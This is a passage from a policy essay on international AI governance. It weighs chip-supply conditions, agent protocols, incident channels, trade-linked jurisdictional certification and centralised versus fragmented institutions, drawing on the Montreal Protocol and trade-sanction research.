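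It is more doubtful that the leading powers want such a rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is adoption, not technology. It expects leading AI countries to accept safety conditions because export controls already make access to chips conditional, and because manufacturers could sell to more customers if their chips had safeguards. The commercial argument is good, but *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) finds that several official policies in the United States and China put AI innovation ahead of governance. The American government has so far used its power over chips mainly against China.

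The order of negotiations matters too. Conconi's 2018 survey describes a model in which exporters of polluting goods want a binding promise of free trade before they discuss pollution, because the promise strengthens their bargaining position. Countries that import chips have a similar reason to secure supplies before they discuss safety. If exporters guarantee deliveries through a group like Pax Silica and raise safety only afterwards, they can no longer offer those guarantees in exchange for safety commitments.

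#### Agent protocols

Agent protocols leave much less room for safety rules because companies can use gateways, websites or email instead. If direct dealings between agents are worth 100 to a seller and these alternatives are worth 85, the seller will accept rules that cost up to 15. That is probably enough for a verified identity, a record of orders and a contact for complaints.

Excluding an agent is easy, because each seller's software can refuse an invalid identity and serve the next customer. A safety rule could therefore apply to agents that trade openly, but not to the training of the underlying models or their use inside a company.

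#### Incident channels

A leading developer loses little if it is cut off from a pool of incident reports. A government's threat to close a direct line to another government is not very credible, because it would stop receiving warnings too. These channels can deal with known accidents when the developer wants help or fears being blamed for an attack, but they don't give a developer much reason to reveal a failure that nobody else has noticed.

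#### Hazards that all three would miss

| Hazard | Chip supply | Agent protocols | Incident channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, declared training runs | Could set conditions | No | No |
| Harmful agents in open commerce | No | Could identify and exclude them | Could warn others afterwards |
| Known accidents | No | Could help trace the agent | Yes |
| Secret training | Could limit its scale | No | Only if an insider reports it |
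| Dangerous internal use | Only if inspectors can check how chips are used | No | Only if someone reports it |
| Models already released | No, since a copy can run on a few chips | Only if the copy trades openly | Could record the harm |

Combining all three measures would not help much with the last three hazards, because conduct that escapes one of the measures tends to escape the others. For example, a company that secretly trains a model on chips it already owns and uses the model only internally doesn't need a new chip delivery, an agent identity or anyone else's reports.

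### Creating dependence through trade

If no existing network covers a hazard, governments could make access to something else conditional on following the safety rule. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did this for chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, from Inside Climate News, recounts that the treaty combined limits on the chemicals with a ban on trading them. Countries that stayed outside therefore lost access to members' markets.

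*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that opened up to trade ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster. This is consistent with the threat of trade restrictions working, although governments that favour open trade may also be more willing to join treaties.

#### How jurisdictional certification would work

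Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a broader version for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries and other jurisdictions rather than individual companies. To get a certificate, a country would have to adopt the organisation's minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. The scheme would not cover military AI.

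One version of the standards would require national licences for three things:

- developing and deploying models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations
- companies that use more than a certain amount of compute for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

At the speed assumed earlier for the company in Texas, 1,000 chips would reach the threshold for models in about 29 days. The company's 100,000 chips would reach it in about seven hours, so the rule would cover far more than today's frontier models unless the organisation raised the threshold. Under the proposal, the organisation would adjust the threshold as algorithms improve.

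Certified countries would then restrict trade with the rest. If Brazil had no certificate, a Brazilian company could not sell Germany a car safety system that contained Brazilian AI. A German carmaker could not sell cars containing the same AI in Japan, because the ban would cover the whole supply chain. Certified countries could also stop exporting advanced chips to Brazil. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would help leading countries protect their developers' secrets. The organisation could also monitor companies directly for countries that lacked the staff to do it themselves.

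Trager and colleagues propose eventually making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would lose its own certificate, so countries would enforce the restrictions by default. This addresses the usual problem that each government would rather leave enforcement to others.

#### Starting it and keeping it together

The first country to join would pay for compliance but gain little, because the others would still trade freely. Suppose certification costs 30 a year and access to each other member's market is worth 5. Joining pays only if there are more than six other members. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) shows that a credible threat of sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the agreement has a minimum participation clause. In this example, the clause might delay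 the treaty until eight countries had joined. Countries could then sign early without risk, and if the threat persuaded everyone to join, nobody would have to restrict trade.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade. Suppose a country earns 50 from selling AI products to the United States, 30 from the EU and 20 from everyone else, and certification again costs 30. If all these markets require a certificate, losing it costs the country 100. If the United States leaves, the country can sell there without a certificate, so losing it costs only 50. If the EU leaves too, losing the certificate costs 20, which is less than the 30 it costs to be certified, so the country does better by leaving as well.

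The plan therefore depends on the support of the largest markets. Other countries could threaten Brazil fairly credibly, but would find it much harder to stop importing everything made with American models. If the United States opposed the plan, its partners would probably exempt American products or abandon it.

#### What customs officers can see

Another difficulty is that a product may not show how it was made. Barrett's 2008 paper points out that two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions, which makes a carbon tax at the border hard to calculate. Two companies could likewise use different AI models to design identical brake discs. If countries are certified, a customs officer doesn't have to judge each model's safety, but still needs to know which models the supplier used. Anyone can also download an openly released model from an uncertified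 country and use it without leaving a trace in the product.

Governments could avoid this problem by banning a wide range of goods from uncertified countries, including goods unrelated to AI. But Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. International trade law allows some restrictions that protect human life or health, provided they aren't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A ban on Brazilian coffee because of Brazil's AI laws would be hard to defend on that basis.

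The plan is most promising for AI services that customers buy openly and for advanced chips, because regulators can identify the supplier. It would do much less about secret training or copied models. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later, which seems more realistic than waiting for a universal agreement. But the group would need to include enough large markets for exclusion to matter.

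### One central body or many

Certification would also need an institution to run it, and many forums already deal with AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that existing bodies added AI to their agendas while governments set up new bodies, but that only a few states take part continuously in the most important work. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is one of the newer bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that AI governance may develop into a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge.

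Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other fields to assess whether one body would do better. They found several advantages:

- **Power:** The World Trade Organization is influential enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.
- **Cost:** Small countries and civil society groups can't afford to attend meetings everywhere.
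- **Consistency:** Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with others that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

They also found that large institutions are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut. A central body can also become outdated, or give companies a single place to lobby. Important countries may stay out if its rules are strict, and it may achieve little if it weakens the rules to include them.

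When there are several bodies, governments can forum shop, taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give them the answer they want. Cihon and colleagues think this can help or hurt. Campaigners for a landmine ban left a deadlocked forum and got a treaty elsewhere, but a powerful country can move an issue to a body with no real authority.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing bodies coordinated well enough before deciding whether to create one. Six years later, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) finds that limited coordination among institutions still hinders their response to systemic risks to fundamental rights. It recommends shared vocabularies and technical standards, which would be easier to agree on than a new authority.

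A central body would not remove the underlying disagreements. Cihon and colleagues note that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had strong American support from the start, so their influence may partly reflect American power. An AI organisation that the United States or China opposed would lack that advantage, even if it were well designed.

### Could the safety rule damage its host?

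Negotiators could instead add AI safety to a body that already works, such as the ITU, but this could harm both the safety rule and the body's ordinary work. Engineers who meet to agree on message formats may not be qualified to judge dangerous models, and governments may start sending diplomats to block proposals instead of experts to improve them. Each extra issue also makes negotiations longer and more expensive, according to Conconi's 2018 survey.

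The split in Dubai supports this objection, and the linked agreements in the earlier example show how a burdensome safety rule can cause a trade agreement to fail when it would have survived alone. An agent protocol would face this danger sooner than the chip supply chain because its members could leave more easily.

Attaching a safety rule doesn't always cause this harm. Members had their own reasons to want security rules at SWIFT and priority for distress calls, and both were closely related to the host's work. Verified identity for AI agents is similar. A limit on training runs is very different, because it would be expensive for leading developers and has nothing to do with whether their agents can exchange messages.

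Governments can protect an agreement they already need by putting a disputed safety rule in a separate one, as the 1906 radio conference did with messages between ships. Countries that reject the rule can then stay in the main agreement. But if they lose nothing by refusing, the rule has little force. Individual countries can strengthen it by making access to their ports, markets or chips conditional on compliance, as the United States does with air routes. These countries then decide how strictly to apply the rule and to whom, so others may see it as a tool of American or European power, even if they agree with its aim.
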